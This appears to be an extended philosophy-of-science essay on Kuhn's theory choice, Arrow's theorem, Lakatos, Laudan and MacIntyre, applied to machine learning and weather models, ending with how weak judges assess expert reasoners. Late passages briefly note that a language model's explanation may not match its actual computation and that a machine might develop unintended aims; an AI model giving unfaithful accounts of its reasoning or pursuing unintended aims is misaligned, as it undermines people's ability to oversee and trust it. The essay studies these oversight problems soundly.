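Proust's dispute with another chemist, Claude Louis Berthollet, was harder to settle by measurement. Berthollet believed that the proportions of the elements in a compound could vary. Proust believed they were fixed, and he classed anything with variable proportions as a mixture. If the two men had weighed the same sample and found that its proportions varied, Berthollet would have counted this as evidence for his view, while Proust would have said that the sample wasn't a compound.

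### Standards and lost answers

Newton's theory of gravity describes how strongly bodies attract one another but doesn't explain what causes the attraction. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected a theory of motion to explain the cause, and many rejected Newton's because it didn't. Once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped treating the cause of gravity as a scientific question.

Something similar happened when Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced the theory of phlogiston. Chemists who believed in phlogiston thought a metal was its ore combined with phlogiston. This common ingredient explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Lavoisier's theory accounted far better for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, but it did not explain why metals are alike, and it discouraged chemists from asking.

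Philosophers now call this *Kuhn loss*. It happens when a new paradigm gives up a question the old one had answered. The loss need not be permanent. Kuhn thought general relativity had arguably answered the question about gravity, and he noted that chemists returned to the qualities of substances in the twentieth century.

Phlogiston does not exist, so chemists lost only a false answer, but they had to choose between the theories before they knew that.

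Kuhn loss also makes it hard to count solved problems. Suppose an old paradigm recognises ten problems and solves eight. A new one dismisses three of the ten as bad questions, though the old paradigm had solved all three. It solves six of the seven it keeps, as well as four of five new problems that the old paradigm doesn't recognise or solve.

| Problems that count | Solved by the old paradigm | Solved by the new paradigm |
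|---|---|---|
| The ten on the old list | 8 | 6 |
| The twelve on the new list | 5 | 10 |
| The seven on both lists | 5 | 6 |

Each paradigm does better on its own list of problems. The new one does slightly better on the problems they share, but a supporter of the old one can reply that this comparison leaves out three of the old paradigm's successes.

### Five shared values

Kuhn wrote that proof can't settle a dispute between paradigms, and that a scientist who resists a new one for life isn't necessarily violating scientific standards. Critics accused him of reducing the choice to mob psychology. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), he replied that scientists do have good reasons for choosing one theory over another. He listed five standard features of a good theory but didn't claim the list was complete.

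| Value | What a good theory does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Agrees with existing experiments and observations |
| Consistency | Contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories on related subjects |
| Scope | Explains much more than it was first designed to explain |
| Simplicity | Brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected |
| Fruitfulness | Leads to new phenomena, or to new connections between known ones |

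Scientists who share these values can still choose differently, partly because they may apply the same value in different ways. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in Copernicus's system as in Ptolemy's, so astronomers who did these calculations had no reason to find Copernicus's system simpler. But Kepler and Galileo cared about a different kind of simplicity. Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain in outline why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, while Ptolemy needed two.

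Scientists may also weigh the values differently when they conflict. Consistency favoured Ptolemy's system, because the physics of the time used a stationary central Earth to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Accuracy favoured neither system until Kepler revised Copernicus's, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Each of two rival theories can also be more accurate about different facts. The oxygen theory better explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory better explained why metals are alike, so chemists had to decide which mattered more.

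Okasha (2011) argues in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that the problem of applying values such as simplicity is really one of weighting. "Simplicity" can be split into ease of calculation and a small number of circles, both fairly clear, which leaves scientists with six values to weigh instead of five.

Kuhn thought that such disagreement could be useful. If every astronomer had waited for Copernicus's system to become more accurate before adopting it, nobody would have done the work that made it so. Early adopters of a new paradigm rely mostly on its promise, because it has usually solved only a few of its problems. Occasionally an experiment confirms that promise dramatically, though Kuhn thought such cases were extremely rare. In one case, Siméon Poisson, an opponent of Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, showed that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a disk,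 which seemed absurd. French resistance to the theory collapsed after the physicist François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to the word "values" because it suggests that scientists can choose their criteria as they please. Kuhn thought scientists learn the criteria through their training rather than choose them, but he allowed them a lot of freedom in applying and weighting the criteria.

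### Arrow's theorem

Kuhn believed there are many reasonable rules for combining the five values, but no neutral way to choose the right one. Okasha asked whether any reasonable rule exists, using a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about how a society can combine its members' preferences. In an election, voters rank the candidates, and a rule turns their rankings into a single overall ranking. Okasha replaced the voters with criteria such as accuracy, and the candidates with theories.

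The most obvious rule is majority voting, which places one theory above another if it does better on more criteria. Here is how three criteria might rank three theories:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | T1 | T2 | T3 |
| Scope | T2 | T3 | T1 |
| Simplicity | T3 | T1 | T2 |

T1 beats T2 on accuracy and simplicity, T2 beats T3 on accuracy and scope, and T3 beats T1 on scope and simplicity. Each theory loses to another on two of the three criteria, so majority voting among the criteria produces a cycle rather than an overall ranking.

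Arrow proved that replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule of the same kind won't remove the difficulty. With at least three theories and several criteria, no rule that turns their rankings into an overall ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories. |
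| Weak Pareto | If one theory is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two. |
| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion always decides the order whenever it ranks one theory above another. |

The independence condition is the least obvious, and a points system shows what it rules out. Give each theory two points for coming first on a criterion, one for coming second and none for coming last. Suppose accuracy and scope both give the order T1, T2, T3, while simplicity gives T2, T1, T3. T1 then beats T2 by five points to four. If someone discovers that T3 is simpler than T1, though not simpler than T2, T1 loses a point and ties with T2. The independence condition rules out this change because every criterion still ranks T1 and T2 in the same order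 as before.

Okasha thinks the four conditions are as reasonable for choosing theories as for electing candidates. If so, Kuhn was wrong to say that scientists have too many acceptable rules, because they have none. That would threaten the rationality of science more than anything Kuhn claimed.

### Ways around the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two theories, where majority voting works. Most of Kuhn's main examples are choices between two theories, such as oxygen and phlogiston. But scientists often have more options. Climate researchers compare many models, and a correlation between A and B might mean that A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both.

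Scientists could instead rank theories by accuracy and use the other criteria only to break ties. The philosopher Ernan McMullin argued that the other criteria matter only as signs of accuracy. Okasha objects that real data contain errors. Scientists who always prefer the closest fit will choose a complicated curve that passes through every point on a graph, even though it fits the errors as well as the pattern and may predict the next point badly.

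Another way out is to drop the requirement that a rule work for every possible set of rankings. If simpler theories were always less accurate, for example, the simplicity ranking would be the reverse of the accuracy ranking, and the circle above couldn't occur. But accuracy and simplicity would then cancel out in every majority vote, so scope would always decide, which would make it a dictator. Okasha warns that a restriction on the rankings may not be the right sort to help.

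Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga criticised this use of Arrow's theorem, and Okasha later replied to them. One objection is that the criteria can rank a given set of theories in only a few ways. Copernicus's system needs a certain number of circles, and no discovery will change that, so a rule for comparing it with Ptolemy's doesn't have to work for every conceivable ranking. The objection is strong where the rankings are largely fixed, but it doesn't provide a general rule for theories nobody has proposed yet, and even fixed rankings might produce a cycle.

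Okasha's preferred solution comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that rankings leave out a lot of information, such as how much more accurate one theory is than another. Suppose scientists can measure accuracy, scope and simplicity on scales with a natural zero, as they measure length. The scores below produce the same three rankings as before.

| Theory | Accuracy | Scope | Simplicity | Product of the three scores | Product with scope squared |
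|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 | 288 |
| T2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 64 | 512 |
| T3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 250 |

Multiplying the scores puts T1 first and removes the circle. The criteria don't need a common unit, since doubling every accuracy score would double every product and leave the order unchanged. But squaring the scope scores before multiplying gives scope more weight and puts T2 first. For scores above zero, both rules meet Arrow's other three conditions, in versions that allow for amounts. Measuring amounts can therefore avoid Arrow's problem, but it tends to bring back Kuhn's because many rules are again acceptable, a consequence Okasha accepts.

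Statisticians already use rules of this sort. One of them, the *Akaike criterion*, scores a hypothesis by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity:

score = log-likelihood − k

The *log-likelihood* is the logarithm of the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and k is the number of adjustable constants. A straight line has two, and a curve with an added squared term has three. If their log-likelihoods are −12 and −11.5, the line scores −14 and the curve −14.5, so the line ranks higher even though the curve fits better. Another definite rule ranks theories by multiplying each one's initial probability by the probability it gives to the evidence, as in the calculation about Galileo and Bellarmine. Supporters of each rule argue that it is the correct one, and Okasha leaves open whether their arguments succeed.

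Critics doubt that this escape works for the large disputes that interested Kuhn. Okasha himself finds it hard to make sense of the claim that two theories differ more in fruitfulness than two others do. Gaertner and Wüthrich, in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, propose a less demanding method that grades each theory on each criterion with verdicts such as "good" or "poor". Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, also uses grades. A grade carries more information than a rank, since the best of three theories may still be poor. But "good" for simplicity then has to count about as much as "good" for accuracy, and scientists who weigh the two criteria differently may not agree that it does.

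### Kuhn on progress and relativism

Kuhn did think that science makes progress through revolutions. Part of his explanation is that a revolution ends with a complete victory for one side, whose members will naturally regard the result as progress. They also write the next textbooks, which present earlier scientists as having worked on today's problems. Newton, for example, credited Galileo with discovering how a constant force of gravity makes bodies fall, but Galileo's discussion of falling bodies rarely mentions forces.

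Kuhn also thought that scientists can solve more problems, or more important ones, after a revolution, despite Kuhn loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that a new paradigm is worth adopting only if it solves most of the problems that put the old one in crisis and keeps much of the old one's success. He later added that it must keep nearly all of the old one's ability to solve quantitative problems, such as predicting where a planet will be, but may lose some qualitative explanations, such as why metals are alike.

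This seems to conflict with his claim that the two sides have no neutral way to count problems. His emphasis on quantitative problems partly resolves the conflict, because both sides can usually check a predicted position. But it also gives more weight to the problems modern physics is good at solving. A follower of Aristotle who mainly wanted to know what causes motion could say that Newton had won by answering a different question.

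Kuhn thought a theory could solve more problems than its predecessor without being closer to the truth. He later said it made no sense to call one theory closer to the truth than another, because we can't step outside all theories to compare the kinds of things they describe with what is really there. He compared science to evolution, in which species adapt to their surroundings without moving towards an ideal organism. Scientists can likewise improve their theories by solving problems without approaching a final theory.

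Critics called this relativism. Kuhn answered them in a 1969 postscript to the book's second edition, which compared the development of the sciences to an evolutionary tree. He argued that a neutral observer could tell later theories from earlier ones on the same branch by how accurately they predict and how many problems they solve. Dallas Baptist University's *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript* explains that he denied being a relativist in the sense of someone who thinks science cannot progress. But he accepted that two scientists with the same evidence can reasonably choose different theories for a time.

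Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, objects that Kuhn's values have no epistemological grounding and so make science objective only in a minimal sense. Sankey wants methods that reliably lead to the truth. Kuhn has a fairly good answer for accuracy, since anyone who wants to predict eclipses has a reason to prefer a theory that predicts them well, whether or not it is true. Simplicity seems harder for him to defend. The Akaike criterion gives a reason to prefer simpler curves when data contain errors, but it doesn't tell an astronomer whether to measure a theory's simplicity by the number of circles it uses or by the hours of calculation it requires.

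## Judging across paradigms, and how far the answers carry over to machines

Kuhn thought a new paradigm could solve more problems than the old one, but he gave no procedure for judging this when the two sides disagree about what counts as a problem. Several philosophers tried to supply one. Imre Lakatos asked which side predicts surprising facts. Larry Laudan asked whether each side's aims, methods and theories fit together. Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor asked which side can explain the other's failures. Michael Friedman wanted a new framework to preserve the results of the one it replaces.

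### Predicting something new

Popper held that scientists should give up a theory once its predictions fail. Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, noticed that good scientists often don't. He thought astronomers were right, for example, to keep Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one, even though they had known for decades that it couldn't account for a shift in Mercury's orbit.

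The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains the logic behind this. Newton's laws imply where a planet will appear only when an astronomer adds *auxiliary hypotheses*, such as the positions and masses of the other planets. If the planet appears somewhere else, at least one of the laws or hypotheses is false, but logic doesn't determine which.

Lakatos used the term *research programme* for a series of theories that share a *hard core* of central claims. Its supporters keep the core and change the auxiliary hypotheses, which form a *protective belt* around it. They also share some idea of what to change. A Newtonian who finds a planet off course, for example, looks for an unknown body pulling on it.

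Scientists could protect any theory forever in this way, so Lakatos added a test. A programme is *progressive* if each new theory in the series predicts novel facts and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the new theories predict nothing novel, or if their novel predictions fail. A prediction is novel only if neither a rival programme nor common opinion would have led people to expect it.

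Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back in 1758, after Halley's death. Einstein's theory implied that two stars would appear a different distance apart during a solar eclipse than at night, because the Sun's gravity bends their light. Nobody had thought to compare the two distances before.

This test avoids part of Kuhn's problem. A follower of Descartes could complain that Newton hadn't explained the cause of gravity and still see that the comet had come back.

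The main difficulty is knowing how long to wait for a programme to prove itself. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and Copernicus's followers waited nearly three centuries for Bessel to measure the yearly shift in the stars. Paul Feyerabend objected that a rule with no time limit never requires anyone to give up. The objection is serious for a young scientist deciding which programme to join, but it matters less to someone choosing between two forecasting systems this year, who mainly needs to know which has done better so far.

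### Letting aims, methods and theories correct one another

Laudan's answer in *Science and Values* (1984) applies even when the two sides disagree about aims. Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, describes the view Laudan wanted to replace. On that view, scientists who disagree about facts appeal to shared methods, and those who disagree about methods appeal to shared aims, but those who disagree about aims have nothing left to appeal to.

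Laudan proposed a *reticulated*, or net-like, model instead, in which facts, methods and aims can each give scientists a reason to change the others. The two sides can therefore use whatever they still share to criticise the points on which they differ.

This works because Laudan treated a rule of method as a claim about means and ends. Popper advised scientists not to rescue theories with *ad hoc* hypotheses, meaning hypotheses invented just for that purpose. Laudan read this advice as a claim that avoiding such hypotheses is a way to get theories that run a high risk of being refuted. Scientists can look for evidence on whether that claim is true.

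In medicine, for example, doctors used to test a drug by giving it to patients and seeing whether they got better. They then learned that patients often improve after taking a pill with no active ingredient. Doctors still wanted to find drugs that work, but now had a reason to compare each drug with a dummy pill and to hide from patients which one they were getting. People can also use theories to correct their aims. If the best theory of the atmosphere implies that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day a year ahead, meteorologists have a reason to stop trying.

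John Worrall objected that the model "collapses into relativism". He argued that if every standard can change, people can say only that science has progressed by their current standards. Two communities could start with the same methods and change them one at a time, in different directions, until none of the original methods remain. Each might have a good reason for every step and still conclude that the other has gone backwards.

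Laudan replied that an unchanging method needs justification as much as a changing one, because scientists might always have reasoned the same way and always been wrong. Worrall answered that nobody can go on giving justifications forever, so people eventually have to assert some basic principles dogmatically.

Sankey thinks Laudan does show how a method can be justified by evidence that it achieves its aim. But he agrees that Worrall's regress comes back, because scientists need other methods to collect that evidence. Alston had the same problem when he tried to defend perception without relying on it.

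I think the two positions are closer than they sound. Laudan is right that no particular way of testing drugs has to last forever. But the doctors could correct their method only because they still accepted that a difference between patients who take a drug and similar patients who don't is evidence of the drug's effect. Worrall needs something to stay fixed, but that may be only a few general principles like this one.

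### Explaining why the other side failed

Lakatos rejected incommensurability because he didn't see how scientists could change theories rationally if it existed. According to Miner, in *Lakatos and MacIntyre on Incommensurability and the Rationality of Theory-change*, Lakatos compared rival theories by reconstructing them in a common vocabulary, and was willing to leave what scientists had actually thought to the footnotes. MacIntyre objected that the history has to be true, because otherwise, as Miner puts it, the philosopher justifies only a switch from one caricature to another.

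In *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science* (1977), MacIntyre compared scientific revolutions with crises in people's lives. His example is Hamlet, who returns to the Danish court and can't tell what has happened because he no longer knows which interpretation of events to trust. In a passage Corfield quotes in *More about MacIntyre* (2006), MacIntyre says such a crisis ends when the person finds a new story that explains both why the old beliefs made sense and how they could have been so misleading. The new story may fail too, so the most anyone can claim is to have the best account so far.

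For science, this becomes a two-part test. The old theory has to fail by its own standards, and the new one has to avoid that failure and explain why it happened. The two theories need to share a subject, but they don't need to share criteria. Newton and later physicists, for example, meant different things by "mass", but they all used the word for the property that determines how bodies move relative to one another.

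Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher who took up MacIntyre's idea, illustrated it with the flight of a cannonball. Aristotle's followers believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it. They knew the cannonball was a problem for this view, since nothing obvious pushes it after it leaves the cannon, and philosophers in Padua looked in vain for something that did. Galileo and his successors held that a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it. If they are right, nothing needs to push the cannonball, which explains why the Paduans found nothing. Aristotle's followers couldn't explain in a similar way how Galileo had gone wrong.

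Taylor also considered a deeper disagreement about what understanding is. Before Galileo, many scholars thought that understanding nature meant grasping its meaningful order and humans' proper place in it. Modern scientists look for causes that people can use to make things happen. A supporter of the older view could say that better machines have nothing to do with understanding.

Taylor thought that neither side could have won this argument before there were results. But the older view left little room for practical skill to produce exact and universal discoveries. Its supporters already accepted that knowing how to get things done is a kind of understanding, though a lower one. When this lower kind began to produce precise laws that held everywhere, they had to explain its success and had no good way to do so.

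Miner raises two difficulties. It may be hard to tell whether a theory has failed or only run into a temporary problem, since its supporters and opponents will describe the same events differently. A theory can also succeed by having easy standards. A forecaster who promises to be within 15 degrees of tomorrow's temperature will hardly ever fail, while one who promises to be within 1 degree will fail often but be more useful. Miner suggests that MacIntyre could let a tradition with very high standards revise them without losing its identity, but MacIntyre would then have to say what makes it the same tradition.

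### Recovering the old framework

Immanuel Kant thought people need certain principles before they can test any claim about nature. He thought the principles for physics included Euclid's geometry and basic laws of mechanics, which physicists no longer accept as exact. In *Kant, Kuhn, and the Rationality of Science* (2002), Friedman defends a version of Kant's view in which the principles change when paradigms do. An astronomer can't test Newton's law of gravity, for instance, without already having a definite idea of acceleration, which depends on the laws of motion and on calculus. Einstein's theory of gravity depends in the same way on the mathematics of curved space.

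In *Dynamics of Reason*, Friedman uses this idea to defend scientific objectivity while accepting that revolutions are radical. He requires the new framework to contain the old one as an approximate special case. Successive frameworks then form a convergent series.

The rule for adding speeds shows what this means. Suppose a train moves at speed u and someone on it throws a ball forward at speed v, as measured on the train. Newton's physics gives the ball a speed of u + v relative to the ground. Einstein's gives it

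w = (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

where c is the speed of light. If u and v are both half the speed of light, Newton's rule gives c and Einstein's gives 0.8c. If they are both 100 metres per second, the two answers differ by about one part in ten trillion. Einstein's rule therefore shows why Newton's worked for everything that people could measure at the time, and also where it stops working.

Kuhn denied that physicists recover Newton's theory in this way. He argued that they recover equations that look like Newton's, but whose symbols keep their relativistic meanings. He is right that the two theories are not the same at low speeds, though an engineer checking whether the old calculations are still safe needs to compare only their numerical predictions.

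Van Dyck (2008), in *Dynamics of Reason and the Kantian Project*, asks what entitles Friedman to expect the series of frameworks to converge. A realist could say that it converges because each framework is closer to the truth, but this would compromise Friedman's Kantian view that frameworks are what make claims about nature testable. Friedman instead appeals to convergence as an ideal that guides reason. Van Dyck thinks this isn't enough either, and it seems that scientists could aim at convergence without ever achieving it. Three frameworks are also weak evidence about the next one, even if the move from Aristotle to Newton to Einstein looks convergent.

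Friedman's test also suits some sciences better than others. Physicists can derive Newton's rule from relativity by considering low speeds, but chemists can't derive the phlogiston theory from the oxygen theory by making some quantity very small.

### A change of standards in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have also had a dispute that looks like a change of paradigm. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, studied *model-types*, families of programs that find patterns in data in the same general way. Examples include *deep learning*, which uses neural networks with many layers, and *decision trees*, which sort cases using a series of simple questions.

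Dotan and Milli argue that a model-type guides research much as a paradigm does. Researchers take its early successes as a sign that it will work elsewhere and try to extend it. When it fails, they adjust its settings or say that it needs more data or computing power, much as Lakatos's scientists change their auxiliary hypotheses. But a model-type, unlike Newton's laws, isn't a theory about the world.

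Their main example is ImageNet, an annual contest held from 2010 to 2017 in which programs sorted images into 1,000 classes. Nobody entered a deep learning model in the first two years, when the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut this to 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the next entry. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning.

Better performance alone doesn't seem to explain why researchers switched to deep learning. Dotan and Milli point out that one team had already won four other vision contests with deep learning before the 2012 result, with much less effect. ImageNet was different partly because of its size. In 2010 it had about 1.46 million images, while the older PASCAL contest had fewer than 20,000. Some researchers had doubted that such a large collection was useful. After AlexNet, many believed that progress would come from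 more data and computing power, the conditions that suit deep learning best.

Suppose that after training on 1,000 images, an older method gets 20% of new images wrong and a neural network gets 35% wrong. After training on a million images, the older method gets 15% wrong and the network 5%. The network is then better for a company with a million images, but the older method is better for a clinic with 1,000. Researchers who compare the methods only on the larger collection are assuming that the company's problem matters more than the clinic's.

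Dotan and Milli conclude that different model-types have incommensurable standards of success, even though their supporters understand one another's words and see the same results. They add that the standards carry political values, because large collections of personal data raise privacy questions and expensive hardware gives more power to rich companies. One alternative they mention is to report accuracy as a function of the amount of computation used.

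Dotan and Milli are right that AlexNet's victory didn't show that deep learning was better for every purpose. But supporters of both methods could accept all four error rates in the example and disagree only about which ones to care about. Laudan's approach helps with that disagreement. Researchers had assumed, for instance, that a model that does better on ImageNet will do better on other vision tasks, which is a claim about means and ends. Dotan and Milli quote a 2019 paper by Simon Kornblith and colleagues saying that nobody had tested this systematically. Kornblith and colleagues tested it and found that it mostly held, although training on ImageNet first gave little benefit on some specialised image collections.

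### Whether people and machines differ as paradigms do

The ImageNet dispute was between people who preferred different machines. A person and a machine could differ more deeply, because they may represent the world differently. The numbers inside a neural network needn't correspond to anything people have a word for, and Miller's weather example showed how a change of basic concepts can reverse a judgement of progress. Measures of success can also differ, since developers may train a network to minimise its average error while its users want an explanation or a warning they can act on.

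A human judging a machine is in a position only partly like that of someone judging across paradigms. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they use human words and repeat human arguments, including human views about what counts as evidence. Although this doesn't prove that they calculate as people do, most of what they produce makes sense by human standards, so a complete conflict of standards is unlikely. This reasoning applies less well to a network that learns from satellite measurements.

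People also choose what a machine learns to do. Aristotle's followers argued for their own standard of explanation, but a weather model doesn't argue for the error score it minimises. If its users think the score is a bad one, they can train another model on a different score. A machine might still develop aims that its developers didn't intend, and it would then be more like the followers of a rival paradigm.

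The greatest difference with machines is that no scientists have worked on both sides. Galileo, by contrast, had studied Aristotle's physics before he rejected it. MacIntyre imagined someone in Ireland in 1700 who belonged to both the Irish and the English communities and knew the same place as both St. Columba's oak grove and Londonderry. Each name carried its own assumptions about who had a right to the land. Corfield suggests a mathematical case in which a Chinese scholar in 1600, who knows the classic Chinese texts, learns Euclid's geometry from Jesuit missionaries. Such people may find it hard to choose, but they know from experience what each side can do and where it gets stuck.

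No person has reasoned as a neural network does and then described it to others. Researchers can study a network from outside, and a language model can explain how it reached an answer, but its explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer. This weakens MacIntyre's test more than the others, because that test requires someone who can describe both sides truthfully. Lakatos's test, for example, requires only predictions and a way to check them.

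A common language wouldn't fully replace people who know both sides. Corfield points out that mathematicians could now rewrite both Chinese and Greek mathematics in set theory. They could then check whether each proof was correct, but not whether the result had been worth proving. Similarly, people and machines can compare numerical forecasts exactly but still have to decide which errors matter.

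### Learned and physics-based weather models

Weather forecasting shows how this works in practice. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each box changes. It needs approximate rules for anything smaller than a box, such as most clouds. A learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather. It predicts the weather a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the next one, repeating the process until the forecast covers ten days or more.

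In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a learned weather model, was more accurate than the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures. Each measure covered one quantity, such as temperature, at one height and forecast length. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that GenCast, a learned model that produces many possible forecasts instead of one, beat ECMWF's equivalent system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

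ECMWF put its own learned model into daily use in February 2025, and the American agency NOAA did the same that December. Both kept running their physics-based models. NOAA said its new model was better at predicting the paths of tropical storms but worse at predicting their strength.

Critics complain that some of these scores reward blurred forecasts. Developers trained GraphCast to minimise the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between forecast and observation. Suppose 10 millimetres of rain falls in the second of three places and none in the other two.

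| Forecast | Rain forecast in the three places (mm) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp but misplaced | 10, 0, 0 | 66.7 |
| No rain | 0, 0, 0 | 33.3 |
| Even | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 22.2 |

The sharp forecast has the right amount of rain but is wrong in two places, so the measure counts its mistake twice. It scores worse than a forecast of no rain. The even forecast has the lowest error, although no place gets the 3.3 millimetres it predicts.

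If the storm is equally likely to hit any of the three places, the even forecast is the best answer for someone who wants the smallest squared error. Its squared error is always 22.2, while a forecaster who picks one place will be right a third of the time and have an average squared error of 44.4. But the even forecast is a bad answer for someone who issues flood warnings when a forecast reaches 8 millimetres, because it will never trigger one.

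In 2024, Massimo Bonavita, a scientist at ECMWF, found that forecasts from GraphCast and two other learned models were less physically consistent than physics-based ones, and that this partly explained the learned models' good scores. Dotan and Milli described this pattern, in which a new kind of model does best on the measure that suits it.

Laudan's approach settles the complaint about blurring almost completely. Both sides want forecasts that help people prepare for bad weather, and simple arithmetic shows that a low squared error doesn't guarantee that. So they share a reason to change the method, and developers have changed it. GenCast can produce separate sharp forecasts with the storm in different places, so users can see that each place has about a one in three chance of heavy rain. Its developers also scored it on a measure meant for judging probabilities, so blurring can't explain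 its success.

Lakatos's test is better for the wider contest between learned and physics-based forecasting. Both sides accept thermometer and rain gauge readings, and a forecast of next week's weather is a risky prediction. Learned forecasting has been a progressive research programme, because its supporters answered the complaint about blurring with better models and new successes. But everyday weather resembles the training data, so record-breaking weather is a harder test. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that ECMWF's physics-based model still did better than leading learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. By Lakatos's test, then, the learned models are ahead on ordinary days but behind on some of the days that matter most.

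On MacIntyre and Taylor's test, the older side does surprisingly well. Physics-based models fail by their own standards, for example when their rules for clouds are too crude, but a better forecast from a network doesn't explain why the physics-based model went wrong. Meteorologists can explain a good deal about the network, including why training on squared error blurs its forecasts. They also know that it learned from a record of past weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with a physics-based model, so it isn't surprising that the network picked up some physics.

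Friedman would require that people can recover the equations of physics from the network as an approximation. Nobody has extracted the equations from its weights, but researchers can test whether it behaves as the equations imply. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam did this in 2024 with the learned model Pangu-Weather. They gave it simplified situations unlike its training data, such as a steady source of heat in the tropics, and its responses were physically realistic. Bonavita's results show that the agreement isn't complete. Even a perfect match would recover only the behaviour that the equations predict, and a meteorologist would still need the equations to find out why a storm formed.

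## How a weaker judge can test a stronger reasoner

Most people who use weather forecasts couldn't have made them and can't follow the calculations behind them. They are *weaker judges*, people who assess reasoning that they could not have produced and may not understand. Patients are in the same position with their doctors. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

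### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none firm enough to settle the dispute, and can't become an expert in time. The philosopher John Hardwig had said that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this was too pessimistic and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might have.

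| Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives | The novice can't check many of the premises. |
| Whether other experts agree | They may have copied one another. |
| Ratings and credentials from people who assess experts | These rest on agreement with the people who award them. |
| The experts' interests and biases | A whole field can share a bias. |
| The experts' past records | The novice has to know which past answers were right. |

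Experts' arguments consist largely of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, which novices can't check from their own knowledge. But a novice can still follow the exchange, and if one expert answers every objection and the other can't, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may also be a sign, but a weak one, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Language models reply fluently to almost any objection, whether or not they are right, so their fluency is even weaker evidence. This is a problem for proposals to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

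A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert's correct opinions than with the mistaken ones. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of the true claims in her field and 20% of the false ones. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If a second expert is equally accurate and makes up her mind independently, her endorsement multiplies the odds by another 4, for a total of 16. But if the second expert repeats the first one's opinion 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, her agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so it adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, and copies of a single AI model that share its mistakes add little.

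Information about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a finding that, among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Test results that an AI company publishes about its own model deserve similar caution.

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence, but a novice can't count the expert's successes if only experts can tell which answers are right. He answered that the same statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (novices can judge it too) at another. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the Sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air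 conditioning can't say what would fix a broken system, but can tell whether it works after the engineer has changed a part.

If someone keeps getting such claims right, the novice can infer that they have some special knowledge without knowing how they got it. Luck is a poor explanation when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers. The same inference works for a machine, and it also supports some trust in answers nobody can check yet, as the Galilean strategy did for the telescope.

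Goldman thought that novices can extend their trust from experts with good records to the people those experts have trained. Extending trust from one version of a machine to the next is riskier, because the developers may have changed its training data or what they rewarded. Users therefore have more reason to test the new version.

### Scoring probabilities

Forecasters often give probabilities, and a single outcome can't show that a forecast of 70% was right or wrong. A judge can instead average the errors over many forecasts. The most common way is the *Brier score*:

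Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose two forecasters answer three questions:

| What happened | First forecast | Squared error | Second forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
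| Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.047 | | 0.19 |

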